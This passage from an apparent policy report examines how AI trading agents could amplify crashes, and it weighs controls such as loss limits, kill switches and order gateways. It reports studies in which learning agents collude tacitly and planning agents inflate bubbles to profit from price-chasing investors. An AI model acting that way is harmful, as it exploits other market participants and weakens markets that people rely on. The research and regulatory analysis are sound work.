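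Wang and Saxena made the market two, five and ten times deeper and found that the number of agents needed to cause a crash grew in proportion. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every headline run. By the same scaling, crashing the test-case stock would take about 2,700. By their estimate, 1,500 is only about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the US broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those agents would all have to hold the same stock and act on the same model's decisions.

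The simulated market is safer than a real one in one respect, because its value traders keep buying however far the price falls and never run out of money. In 2010, many firms withdrew from the market. With half as many value traders, the outside crash was 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 agents.

The controls look better than they otherwise would because the stock's value is fixed at $100. The price always returns to that value, so stopping the agents does almost no harm. The simulation also has only one stock, so it can't reproduce the problems of August 2015, when trading pauses in some securities made others harder to value. Stopping agents from trading a fund but not its holdings might cause similar problems.

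The simulated agents are much simpler than real ones. They don't remember earlier trades or communicate with each other, and they see only one stock. A real agent told that its owner is saving for retirement might ignore a five-minute fall. It might also use a newer model, such as GPT-6 Sol, which is already the default in TradingAgents. Better judgement about unconfirmed news would help agents respond to the headline, but it might not reduce price-driven selling, since selling in a falling market may be quite reasonable for a single agent.

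### What published designs include

Wang and Saxena also checked whether existing designs have the controls that worked. They screened 127 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026 and found 15 that described a suitable LLM trading agent in enough detail. None of the 15 describes a way to halt trading without first calling the LLM. Seven have official code releases, and none of these enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or any other loss limit outside the LLM.

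The released code for some trading agents contains less protection against losses than their papers suggest. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither. FinMem's code switches off the cautious mode that is meant to take effect after losses. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never uses. TradingAgents asks the LLM to write a stop-loss level into its report, but nothing in the code acts on it. Knight Capital had the opposite problem, because old code that should have been inactive started trading.

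An LLM did much of the code review, in three separate runs for each release. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings, and a further check against the code confirmed the main findings. The review covers only research designs, and commercial agents may have better controls. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, which may be why their developers left out hard limits.

The gap becomes dangerous when a user connects such a program to a brokerage account. US brokers must block orders that exceed preset limits, but an order to sell 300 shares the customer owns would pass almost any such check. A loss limit written only in the LLM's instructions also can't take effect until the LLM responds. Even in its fastest configuration, TradingAgents took more than four minutes to make a decision, about as long as the steepest part of the 2010 futures crash.

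## Whether AI traders act alike, collude or exploit others

The agents in the simulated crash sold together because they saw the same headline or the same falling price. They didn't consider what other agents would do or learn from one trade to the next. Other experiments give agents these abilities, with results that seem to conflict. AI traders follow the crowd less than people do in one experiment, but in another they all pull out of a healthy fund.

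### A herding test designed for people

Laboratory studies usually define herding narrowly, as ignoring private information to follow the market. Agents that all sell on the same headline aren't herding by that definition.

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 experiment on financial professionals with AI traders. An asset starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and chooses whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The AI version used 32 simulated traders and averaged the results from four LLMs.

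In the first treatment, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed and the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the signal is always best. The LLMs did this in 61% of decisions and people in 46%. People herded in about 5% of decisions and the LLMs never did.

In the second treatment, the asset's value changes only 15% of the time. Informed traders know when it has changed but the market maker doesn't, so the price adjusts too slowly and following the crowd can be profitable. People herded in 6% of decisions. The LLMs again never herded, although herding would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions.

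The LLMs missed these opportunities because they ignored what other traders' actions implied. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. But the trades suggest three more good signals than bad ones, and each signal changes the odds by a factor of 7/3. Even a trader with a bad signal should put the odds that the asset is worth 100 at (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. That gives an expected value of about 84, so buying at 62 was right whatever the signal.

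When the prompt guided the models towards the most profitable decision, they herded 47% of the time and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may reason their way to that decision without being told. The finding that AI herds less than people may therefore not last.

### Learning to run from a healthy fund

In a run on a fund, each investor has to guess what the others will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, studied this with a fund of 50 investors, of whom 30 can leave early. Leaving pays 1. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, so each departure costs the investors who stay. If W investors leave, staying pays

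2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments on a scale from 0 to 1.

| θ | Staying pays, if nobody else leaves | Staying pays, if the other 29 leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Leave |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Do what the others do |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

Some of the AI investors used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learner estimates the payoff of each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the actual payoff. The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds, trying random actions less often as time went on. The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1, an LLM. Each read a description of the game and decided once.

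Q-learners and LLMs both left the fund when it was weak and stayed when it was strong. When the fund's strength (θ) was intermediate, the Q-learners all left below a certain value and all stayed above it, while some LLMs left and others stayed.

The researchers then made the return risky by having the fund pay its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which kept the average payoff the same. The LLMs calculated the average and behaved much as before, but the Q-learners left even when the fund was strong.

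The researchers explain this with the "hot stove effect", in which a bad experience stops the learner from trying an action again. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default lowers a Q-learner's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, and five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from leaving. The chance of any five rounds all ending in default is only 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is likely to happen over so many rounds. The Q-learner then leaves, receives 1 every time, and rarely finds out that staying was better. A lucky streak has no lasting effect, because the Q-learner keeps staying and its estimate comes back down.

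A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many Q-learners may switch to leaving at the same time. Each departure makes staying less attractive, until it pays only 1.05 on average and a learner that randomly tries staying sees almost no benefit. Everyone ends up with 1 instead of 1.6. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, calls this a "lose-lose" outcome.

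Better training could probably weaken the effect. If each payoff moved the estimate by a hundredth instead of a tenth, the Q-learner in this example would leave only after 47 defaults in a row.

The LLMs were unpredictable for middling values of θ, where identical models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When each one instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, their beliefs converged and they left only below roughly the cutoff that theory predicts, about 0.57 with these numbers. Private estimates did not correct the Q-learners' behavior. The study tested only one LLM, in a game without a market price.

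### Mispricing from shared commentary

A bubble forms when traders push a price far above what the asset is worth. Direct evidence on bubbles among LLM traders is scarce, but *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such traders move a price from a known value. In the simulation, a stock's value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90, and the agents see a noisy estimate of that value. Replacing random traders with LLMs brought the price closer to the value for all three models tested.

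The researchers then showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only LLMs, the average pricing error was now five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. For example, if the stock is worth $120, an agent that believes the comments will value it at about $92 to $96 and sell at $100, when it should buy.

This is a bubble in reverse, and comments calling the estimate too low might well inflate the price. But the comments also told agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tests whether they follow instructions. Requiring a second source, which stopped the false headline in the crash simulation, would not have helped because all eight comments agreed.

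### Sharing a model

The Bank of England has warned that firms relying on a few AI models could adopt similar strategies, as Gizmodo reported in 2025. Kohli (2026) tested this concern in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* by simulating automated wealth management with real returns on 20 large US stocks. Each client's agent picks stocks with one of several AI models, then applies risk rules. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. The agents are formulas that imitate LLMs.

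In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use, and two randomly chosen users had a 66% chance of sharing a provider. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views is specific to each client and that 48% of the rest is common to all models. The correlation between two clients' views is then 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. Even with very many clients, their average view varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors (1/0.49). If no two clients shared a model, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

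Concentration did not increase market-wide losses. Kohli finds that when agents managed 5% of the market, they caused a five-day fall of more than 1.4% only 1% of the time. That threshold was no higher when more of them shared a model. An agent sells some stocks to buy the one it favors, so sharing a model mostly crowds clients into the same stocks, as happened to the quant funds before August 2007. The risk rules, by contrast, trigger sales of everything at once.

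The concentration of clients with one provider matters much more when that provider's model goes wrong. When a single provider received false pessimistic information, the market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and 0.19% if it served 10%.

The table shows how possible remedies changed the extreme five-day loss.

| Remedy | Change in extreme loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | About 0% |
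| Much more personalised views | +6% |
| Heavy random noise in agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | -24% |
| Cap on agents' trading on heavy days | -35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for each agent | -52% |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | -63% |

The combined remedy had no measurable cost for clients, while heavy noise cost them over 2% a year, mostly through extra trading. Giving agents different settings worked best when their rules were triggered by volatility, and slowing their trading worked best when the rules were triggered by losses. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the 40% fall by 8.6 percentage points without remedies and by 2.5 points with them, though the second figure is very uncertain.

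Losses grew gradually with the agents' share of the market, from 0.6% at a 1% share to 2.2% at 15%. In the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), a conference transcript, the investor Paul Kedrosky describes simulations with a tipping point at about 6% AI traders, when markets start to move in step. He gives too little detail to explain why the results differ.

The risk of sharing a model depends on what the model decides. Kohli assumes that it affects only an agent's views, and assigns the risk rules separately. If an LLM also decides when to sell everything, sharing it could synchronise the sales that Kohli finds dangerous. The crash simulation supports this view. Mixing three models made the outside crash milder because one of them held its shares.

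Buying models from different companies may not provide that variety. Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value, and compared the rest. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence is limited, since the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Still, a firm that wants variety should test how its models respond to the same falling market instead of relying on the number of suppliers.

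### Measuring correlation without client data

No single platform can see how similarly all clients trade, and platforms can't share client records. Kohli proposes that each platform rescale every client's daily trades to an average of zero and a variance of one, then add the results across clients. A cryptographic method combines the platforms' totals and reveals only the overall sum, with enough random noise added to protect each client.

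The trades of a million clients typically sum to about 1,000 if the clients trade independently, because most of the trades cancel, and to about 1 million if they all trade identically. The effective number of independent traders is the squared number of clients divided by the average squared sum. A typical sum of 707,000 would therefore mean that the million clients act like two independent traders. With 100,000 clients, the noise added for strict privacy changes this estimate by only about 0.2%.

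However, the correlation between clients' trades was a poor warning sign, explaining only about 1% of the differences in later extreme losses across 240 simulated economies. An index that combines the volatility of agents' total trading with market volatility and price impact explained 56%. Platforms could report the total in the same private way, so the method is more useful for measuring agents' combined trading in dollars than for measuring how alike the agents are.

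### Collusion without communication

Trial-and-error learning can also raise agents' profits at the expense of the wider market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning traders with private information about an asset's value into a simulated market with a market maker, random traders and long-term investors.

Informed traders earn more if they all limit their trading. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

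| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 3,750 | 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 | $9,375 |
| 3,333 | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 | $11,111 |

Each trader has an incentive to buy more while the other holds back, which normally leads both to the outcome in the last row. The Q-learners avoided this without communicating, in one of two ways.

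When there was little random trading, the AI traders learned a price-trigger strategy. In the example, a price of $106.25 instead of $105 shows that somebody bought too much, and the traders respond by competing for a while. Overbuying gains a trader $1,563 once but costs $1,389 in each round of competition that follows, so two rounds make it unprofitable.

When there was a lot of random trading, traders could no longer tell from the price who had overbought. The Q-learners still held back, because they had stopped trying aggressive trades after a few went badly by chance. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism sustained collusion.

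The traders make much the same learning error as the investors in the fund experiment, but here it benefits the agents, because a trader who holds back leaves more profit for the others. An investor who leaves a fund makes staying worse for everyone else. The rest of the market loses in either case. Collusion keeps prices further from true values and reduces liquidity, which makes any later selling more damaging.

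Goldstein argues that such experiments should carry over well to real markets, because algorithms can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. But the simulated market may still be too simple or too stable to represent a real one. Evidence from real trading is hard to get because outsiders can't see which firms use which algorithms. In a different simulation, which Thierry Foucault described at the Atlanta Fed conference, algorithms that set an asset's price also tended to settle on uncompetitive prices.

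### Profiting from investors who chase prices

A basic Q-learner only reacts to past results, while a planning agent also predicts how its trades will change its later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulation in which planning agents learned to create bubbles and profit from them.

They target investors who buy because the price has risen. Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110, and every 100 shares traded move the price by $1.

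1. The planning agents buy 1,000 shares, which raises the price to $110. They pay $105 on average.
2. Price-chasing investors buy 1,000 shares and push the price to $120, paying $115 on average.
3. The agents sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $115, and the price falls back to $110.

The agents make $10,000. Half of that comes from the good news, and the other half is what the price-chasers lose. The same strategy works in reverse, when agents drive a price too low and then buy back.

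Coordinating this is harder than holding back. Once the price reaches $120, each agent wants to sell first, because the first share sells for $120 and the last for $110. Before the bubble has formed, the other agents can do little to punish one that doesn't cooperate. The planning agents overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. When price-chasing was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much more fragile.

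The Bank of England similarly warned in 2025 that trading bots might learn that volatility is profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) adds that agents may learn how people respond while people can't reliably anticipate the agents. Agents could also target other programs, such as stop-losses and leveraged funds, whose responses to prices are easy to predict. LLMs may be vulnerable too, since in research cited by Kohli, their forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did.

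### Why the results differ

Whether a model stays invested depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek's R1 stayed in a strong but risky fund, while a later DeepSeek model in the crash simulation usually sold a losing position after a sharp fall. The fund prompt gave a formula for every payoff, so the model could calculate that staying was better, but the crash prompt had no such formula. A model that stays invested in one of these tasks could still pull out in the other.

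How an agent learns also affects how it trades. The Q-learners became too cautious because of streaks of bad luck during practice. An LLM that reads each problem afresh has no such history, but one that keeps a record of its losses might become too cautious as well. The fund experiment couldn't show this because each LLM made only one decision.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) argues that AI could either stabilise the financial system or increase its risks, depending on how its users respond to each other. Shared information can have either effect. In Ross and colleagues' market, an accurate shared estimate brought the price closer to the true value, while misleading shared comments drove it away. Giving agents different information doesn't always make them act differently. In the fund game, private estimates made the LLMs act more alike, but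 also stopped most of the needless departures.

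## Carrying trading controls over to AI agents

AI agents already trade in real markets, mostly for small investors. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to special accounts. By late September over 150,000 customers had opened one, according to Robinhood (2026). The company also announced a built-in agent that can analyse the market, build a strategy and trade around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

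Agents perform nearly 30 million actions a day on the platform, about 200 per account, according to 卜 in *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the news site Wallstreetcn. That figure presumably includes requests for prices and news as well as trades. An agent can use only the money in its own account. By default, its owner must approve each trade, and the owner can also limit the size of a trade.

The separate account is probably the most useful of these controls because it caps the total an agent can spend. With only a $500 limit per trade, an agent can still put $10,000 into one stock by buying it 20 times. Owners can require approval for every trade, but they have to turn that requirement off if they want the agent to trade overnight. None of these controls stops many agents from selling at the same time. The pricing may make that more likely by drawing owners to the same model, since GPT-6 Luna is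 free until the end of the year and the others charge for use.

Professional traders have given AI less freedom. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, trading firms use systems with more autonomy mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other low-risk tasks. Firms find it hard to predict what these systems will do and to keep them within bounds when markets change quickly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October. Of the respondents, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms in general, so they don't show how many agents place trades.

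### What the Bank of England proposes

In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, asked whether AI trading models could threaten financial stability. By April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system as a whole, had asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for further work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank's response to the Treasury Committee. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. The Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

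The most specific ideas come from a June speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, warns that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same trigger, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. She suggests three lines of research:

- whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough;
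- whether an agent's objective could include public policy goals;
- whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading market-wide when faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Breeden offered these as questions, not draft rules. Adding public goals to an agent's objective looks the hardest to enforce. An agent that sold less in a crash to protect the market could leave its owner with larger losses, giving owners a reason to choose a different agent. A regulator would also have to test how the agent behaves under stress, because a sentence about market stability in its prompt is weak evidence of what it will do.

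The July report adds that firms may rely on AI more directly if it starts to outperform their traditional models in tests. It also raises the question of whether regulators could see and contain the resulting collective behaviour, which can't be answered from a single firm's records.

The Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS on a simulated market to study herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison between portfolio managers that follow fixed rules and ones that use an LLM. Researchers will observe how the LLM managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. They also plan to look for what causes correlated decisions, examine amplification under stress and test interventions, according to a BIS summary.

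The comparison with fixed rules can show whether an LLM adds to the danger or merely repeats what simpler programs do. But portfolio managers are only one kind of trader. In November, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). To study liquidity, the researchers would also need to simulate market makers that can withdraw, as many firms did in 2010.

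The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, contains the FPC's newest position. The committee judged that systemically important parts of finance still made limited use of AI agents. It also accepted that agents could destabilise the system even when each one does what its owner intended, and concluded that authorities would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards are adequate. Individual firms already have many duties to control their algorithms.

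### What an AI kill switch would stop

Support for a kill switch has grown since Breeden's speech. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for one ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The switch could stop all trading or only the AI agents.

Halting trading for everyone is technically simple, since exchanges can already do it. Existing halts respond to falling prices, so nobody has to work out whether AI caused the fall. A halt that required proof of a faulty model would probably come too late, given that Knight Capital's staff spent 45 minutes looking for a fault in their own router.

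Stopping only the agents could make a crash worse if they are mostly buying. The table applies the first section's model to a $1 shock, with each share of net selling lowering the price by $0.0005.

| Situation | Shares sold per dollar of decline | Shares bought per dollar of decline | Loop gain | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep trading | 1,800 | 1,000 | 0.40 | $1.67 |
| Halt agents that sell 700 and buy 300 | 1,100 | 700 | 0.20 | $1.25 |
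| Halt agents that sell 300 and buy 700 | 1,500 | 300 | 0.60 | $2.50 |

The regulator would need to know within minutes which case it was in. It would also need AI orders to be labeled, and the line between human and AI orders is unclear. If a Robinhood customer taps "approve" on a trade that an agent proposed, the order could count as either. If labeling orders as human kept firms in the market during a halt, they would have a reason to do it as often as possible.

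A control inside each agent avoids the labelling problem. The rule-based freeze worked well in the simulated crash, but the agents in that simulation did little useful buying and the value traders never left the market. Regulators should test the freeze in a market that depends on AI buyers before requiring it.

### A thousand buyers and two sellers

Outside finance, agents can affect each other through the prices of ordinary goods. Suppose 1,000 agents each buy one item per round from one of two sellers. Each seller charges $10 plus 1 cent for every buyer that round. If the agents split evenly, each pays $15.

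Suppose each agent goes to whichever seller was cheaper in the last round. If seller A was slightly cheaper, all 1,000 go there and pay $20. Seller B had no buyers and a price of $10, so in the next round they all go to B and pay $20 again. They can repeat this forever, paying a third more than necessary, even though every agent is trying to save money.

Most of this can be fixed by letting only a tenth of the buyers at the more expensive seller switch after each round. If all 1,000 start at A, 900 remain after one switch, 810 after two and 729 after three. After seven switches, the two sellers have nearly equal numbers of buyers. Each seller's number then swings between about 474 and 526. Prices stay between $14.74 and $15.26, and the average buyer pays $15.01.

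| Share of the dearer seller's buyers that switch | Long-run price at the dearer seller | Long-run price at the cheaper seller | Average paid | Switches needed to spread out from one seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20.00 | $10.00, with no buyers | $20.00 | Never |
| Half | $16.67 | $13.33 | $15.56 | 1 |
| A tenth | $15.26 | $14.74 | $15.01 | 7 |
| A hundredth | $15.03 | $14.97 | $15.00 | 69 |

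The long-run prices are those the market approaches from most starting points. Slower switching makes prices steadier, but buyers take longer to respond when one seller really does become more expensive. A tenth is a good compromise in this example, but another share might work better with a different number of buyers or a steeper price.

The agents can also adjust to the size of the price gap. If A has d buyers more than 500, it has 2d more than B, so the gap is 2d cents. Let k agents switch for each cent of the gap. The excess then becomes

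d − 2kd = d(1 − 2k).

With k = 0.25, the excess halves every round and disappears. With k = 1, it changes sign but stays the same size, so the agents move back and forth forever. With k above 1, each swing is larger than the last until everyone is on one side. The useful limit therefore applies to how strongly the whole group reacts, which no single agent can observe.

The agents can switch gradually without communicating with each other. Each buyer at the more expensive seller could switch with a probability of 10%, so about a tenth would move. Identical agents that always make the same choice from the same information can't do this, however well they reason.

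The example assumes that the price depends on the number of buyers in the same round. Many shops set prices in advance, so a crowd of agents there would cause shortages and delays first, and higher prices only later.

### Experiments and cases outside finance

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among AI agents into miscoordination, when agents with compatible goals fail to cooperate; conflict, when their goals differ; and collusion, when they cooperate at other people's expense. The two-seller example is miscoordination. Pricing studies have found more evidence of collusion. Much of our practical experience with feedback comes from programs far simpler than an LLM.

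In shopping, the best evidence comes from simulations. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. In such a market, businesses would compete on speed, and thousands of agents could pick the same fast seller even if it was neither cheap nor good. The experiment measured this bias in the models tested, and developers may be able to remove it.

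Pricing programs have already produced a runaway loop. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook about flies on Amazon for $23,698,655.93, plus shipping. Two sellers had used programs that reacted to each other's prices. One set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, perhaps because it didn't own the book and would have to buy it from the other seller. Each full cycle multiplied both prices by

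0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268.

At that rate, a price of $100 passes $23 million in about 52 cycles. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the loop. The mistake did little harm because nobody was forced to buy, whereas a short seller can be forced to buy back shares as the price rises.

Programs can also raise prices by learning not to compete. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning programs that set prices for competing sellers. With two sellers, profits typically rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopoly would earn. Without communicating, the programs learned to cut prices after a rival did, then gradually raise them again.

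German petrol stations provide some real-world evidence of the same effect. In a 2020 working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how they set prices. In places with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% if both adopted it but didn't change if only one did. If the researchers identified the adopters correctly, this pattern suggests the software reduced competition.

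The rules of an advertising auction affect what bidding programs learn. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compared Q-learning bidders in two kinds of auction. The programs learned to keep bids low when the winner paid its own bid, but they competed when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Telling losing bidders the lowest bid that would have won also made the auctions where winners paid their own bids more competitive, because the losers could see what they would have gained by bidding more. An auction operator can therefore reduce collusion without inspecting anybody's program, at least in this simple setting.

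Germany's solar inverters once posed a risk much like that of a shared stop-loss. The electricity grid runs at about 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use. Under the old rules, many inverters switched off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By the end of 2011, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, while the continental European grid kept reserves for a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If enough inverters had switched off at once, a small surplus of power could have become a dangerous shortage.

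Regulators required changes to roughly 315,000 existing solar installations so that they would switch off at different frequencies. Newer inverters reduce their output by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, so at 50.3 hertz they cut output by 4%, whereas an old inverter would have cut all of it. Varying the agents' decision cycles and splitting their orders had a similar benefit in the simulated stock market.

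Computer networks have an equivalent of forced selling. When requests to an overloaded server fail, programs resend them, which adds to the load. If every program tries each request up to three times, a failing server can receive three times its normal traffic. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends limiting retries to 10% of a client's requests, which keeps the increase to about 10%.

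Programs should also avoid retrying at the same moment. In *Exponential Backoff and Jitter* (2015), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, simulated 100 clients competing to update the same record. Adding a random delay before each retry cut total calls by more than half. An AI agent that keeps trying other ways to complete a blocked task could also add to the load, so it needs a limit on all its attempts, not only on exact repeats.

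### What each control needs

Trading controls work because an exchange sees nearly all orders for a security, can stop them, and knows which firm sent each one. Most other settings have only some of these features.

| Setting | Shared signal of trouble | One operator who can halt | Known users | Reversible actions | Activity that can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | Price | Yes | Yes, through brokers | Some trades | Usually |
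| One online marketplace | Prices and stock levels | Yes | Account holders | Refunds and returns | Usually |
| Shopping across many sites | No | No | Often not | Refunds and returns | Usually |
| Advertising auction | The operator sees the bids | Yes | Advertisers | Money only | Usually |
| Electricity grid | Frequency | For large plants | Many small devices unknown | No | Only some use |
| Cloud computing | Errors and delays | Each provider for its own servers | Account holders | Sometimes | Often |

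**Trading halts** need a signal that something is wrong, one operator who can stop everyone, and buyers who will return. An online marketplace could pause sales of a product whose price has risen tenfold in an hour. But if the same agents are buying from hundreds of separate shops, no one can halt sales at all of them. When one shop pauses sales, the agents may crowd into the next. A similar problem occurred in August 2015, when trading pauses in some funds made others harder to price.

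A halt also works only when waiting is fairly harmless. A shopper can usually wait 15 minutes, but an electricity grid has to match supply and demand every second. Its operator can disconnect some users to protect the rest, but that does much more harm than pausing trading in a stock.

Bank deposits are a difficult case in between. The FPC warned that consumers' agents could move deposits faster by responding alike to the same information or incentives. Suppose a bank's customers would normally take 30 days to move £2 billion to a competitor with better interest rates, or about £67 million a day. If their agents move it in an hour, the bank may have to sell assets at a loss to pay everyone. The bank can stop withdrawals, but then customers can't pay their bills. Agents that expect a freeze would also have a reason to withdraw money before it starts, which is the magnet effect again.

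**Order limits** are the easiest control to carry over. They need only a gateway between the agent and the outside world that counts what it has spent, ordered or sent. The gateway can do this without analyzing the agent's reasons or relying on other companies to cooperate. An agent that rents servers, for example, could have a daily budget and a maximum number of machines. As the Knight failure showed, the limit has to cover the total across all the agent's actions.

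The total is hard to calculate if one person has several agents or an agent can hand tasks to other agents. Ten agents might each stay within a $1,000 budget but together spend $10,000. The FPC therefore wants to be able to identify which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. Some banks have gone further and restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. That prevents some unwanted payments but also blocks agents whose owners gave them clear permission.

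**Kill switches** need someone with authority over the agent and a way to cancel what it has already started. Within one firm, a single button can be enough. A shopping agent, however, may run on one company's model inside another company's app and pay a shop with a bank card. The model company can stop responding to the agent's requests, the bank can block the card and the shop can cancel the order, but none of them can do all three.

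*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems for this problem, including identities for agents, separate channels for their traffic and ways to reverse their actions. A shop could use identities to cancel one faulty agent's orders and leave the rest. Identities would help only if most shops checked them and a banned agent couldn't easily get a new one.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave its owner with a problem. If the agent has booked a flight but not a hotel, the owner is left with something like an unhedged position. A good shutdown plan would therefore list unfinished commitments and give a person time to complete or cancel them.

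**Reversing actions** works for many purchases, but someone has to provide the money. The July *Financial Stability Report* notes that payment systems would need arrangements to fund failed, disputed or reversed payments. A shop that refunds 10,000 orders before it gets the goods back may run out of cash, even if every customer is honest. Other actions, such as sending a confidential document, can't be reversed.

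Generous reversal rules can also discourage useful trades, as buyers found after the 2010 flash crash. A shop that may have to take back anything an agent ordered will charge more or refuse agents. Rules on who pays for an agent's mistake are unsettled. According to 卜's article, Robinhood compares its agent's suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend. The FPC says authorities and firms need to settle liability and redress quickly.

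**Accounting for impact** means estimating how an agent's own actions change its environment. In the two-seller example, one agent raises the price by a cent, so it could reasonably ignore its impact. If all 1,000 agents move to one seller, that seller's price is $5 higher than if they split evenly. Only someone who sees many of the agents can estimate that effect.

A company that runs all 1,000 agents could spread them out and save each buyer $5. But it would also have considerable power over the sellers and over buyers who use another company's agents, and competition authorities might reasonably object. Random switching saves nearly as much without giving anyone control of the group.

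**Human approval** works well for rare, expensive actions, but Breeden considers it unrealistic for everything agents do. Checking 200 actions a day at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour. Most people would soon start approving without reading, as a Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings. It makes more sense to require approval above a spending limit, for new recipients, and for anything irreversible.

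### Where the analogy with markets fails

Many of the crashes in earlier sections happened because participants benefited from acting like everyone else, or because a rule required them to. An investor who expects others to leave a fund, for example, does better by leaving too. In the two-seller example, however, agents do better by choosing a different seller from most of the others. If 999 of them go to one seller and pay $19.99, the one that goes to the other pays $10.01. Agents that learn from experience should therefore spread out over time. For the same reason, an agent that picks a less crowded road or a quieter server helps everyone else as well as its owner.

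Ordinary goods markets have other protections. A higher price usually makes shoppers buy less, shops keep stock in reserve, and few people borrow money to buy groceries. Agents can waste money or empty a warehouse without causing a chain of forced purchases.

Building similar controls for all online shopping could also cost far more than the crashes they prevent, because online shopping lacks the central order books and licensed brokers that stock exchanges had before they had AI agents. The controls could favour large platforms, which already have the necessary user accounts and gateways. A small shop can't easily check thousands of agents from companies it has never heard of.

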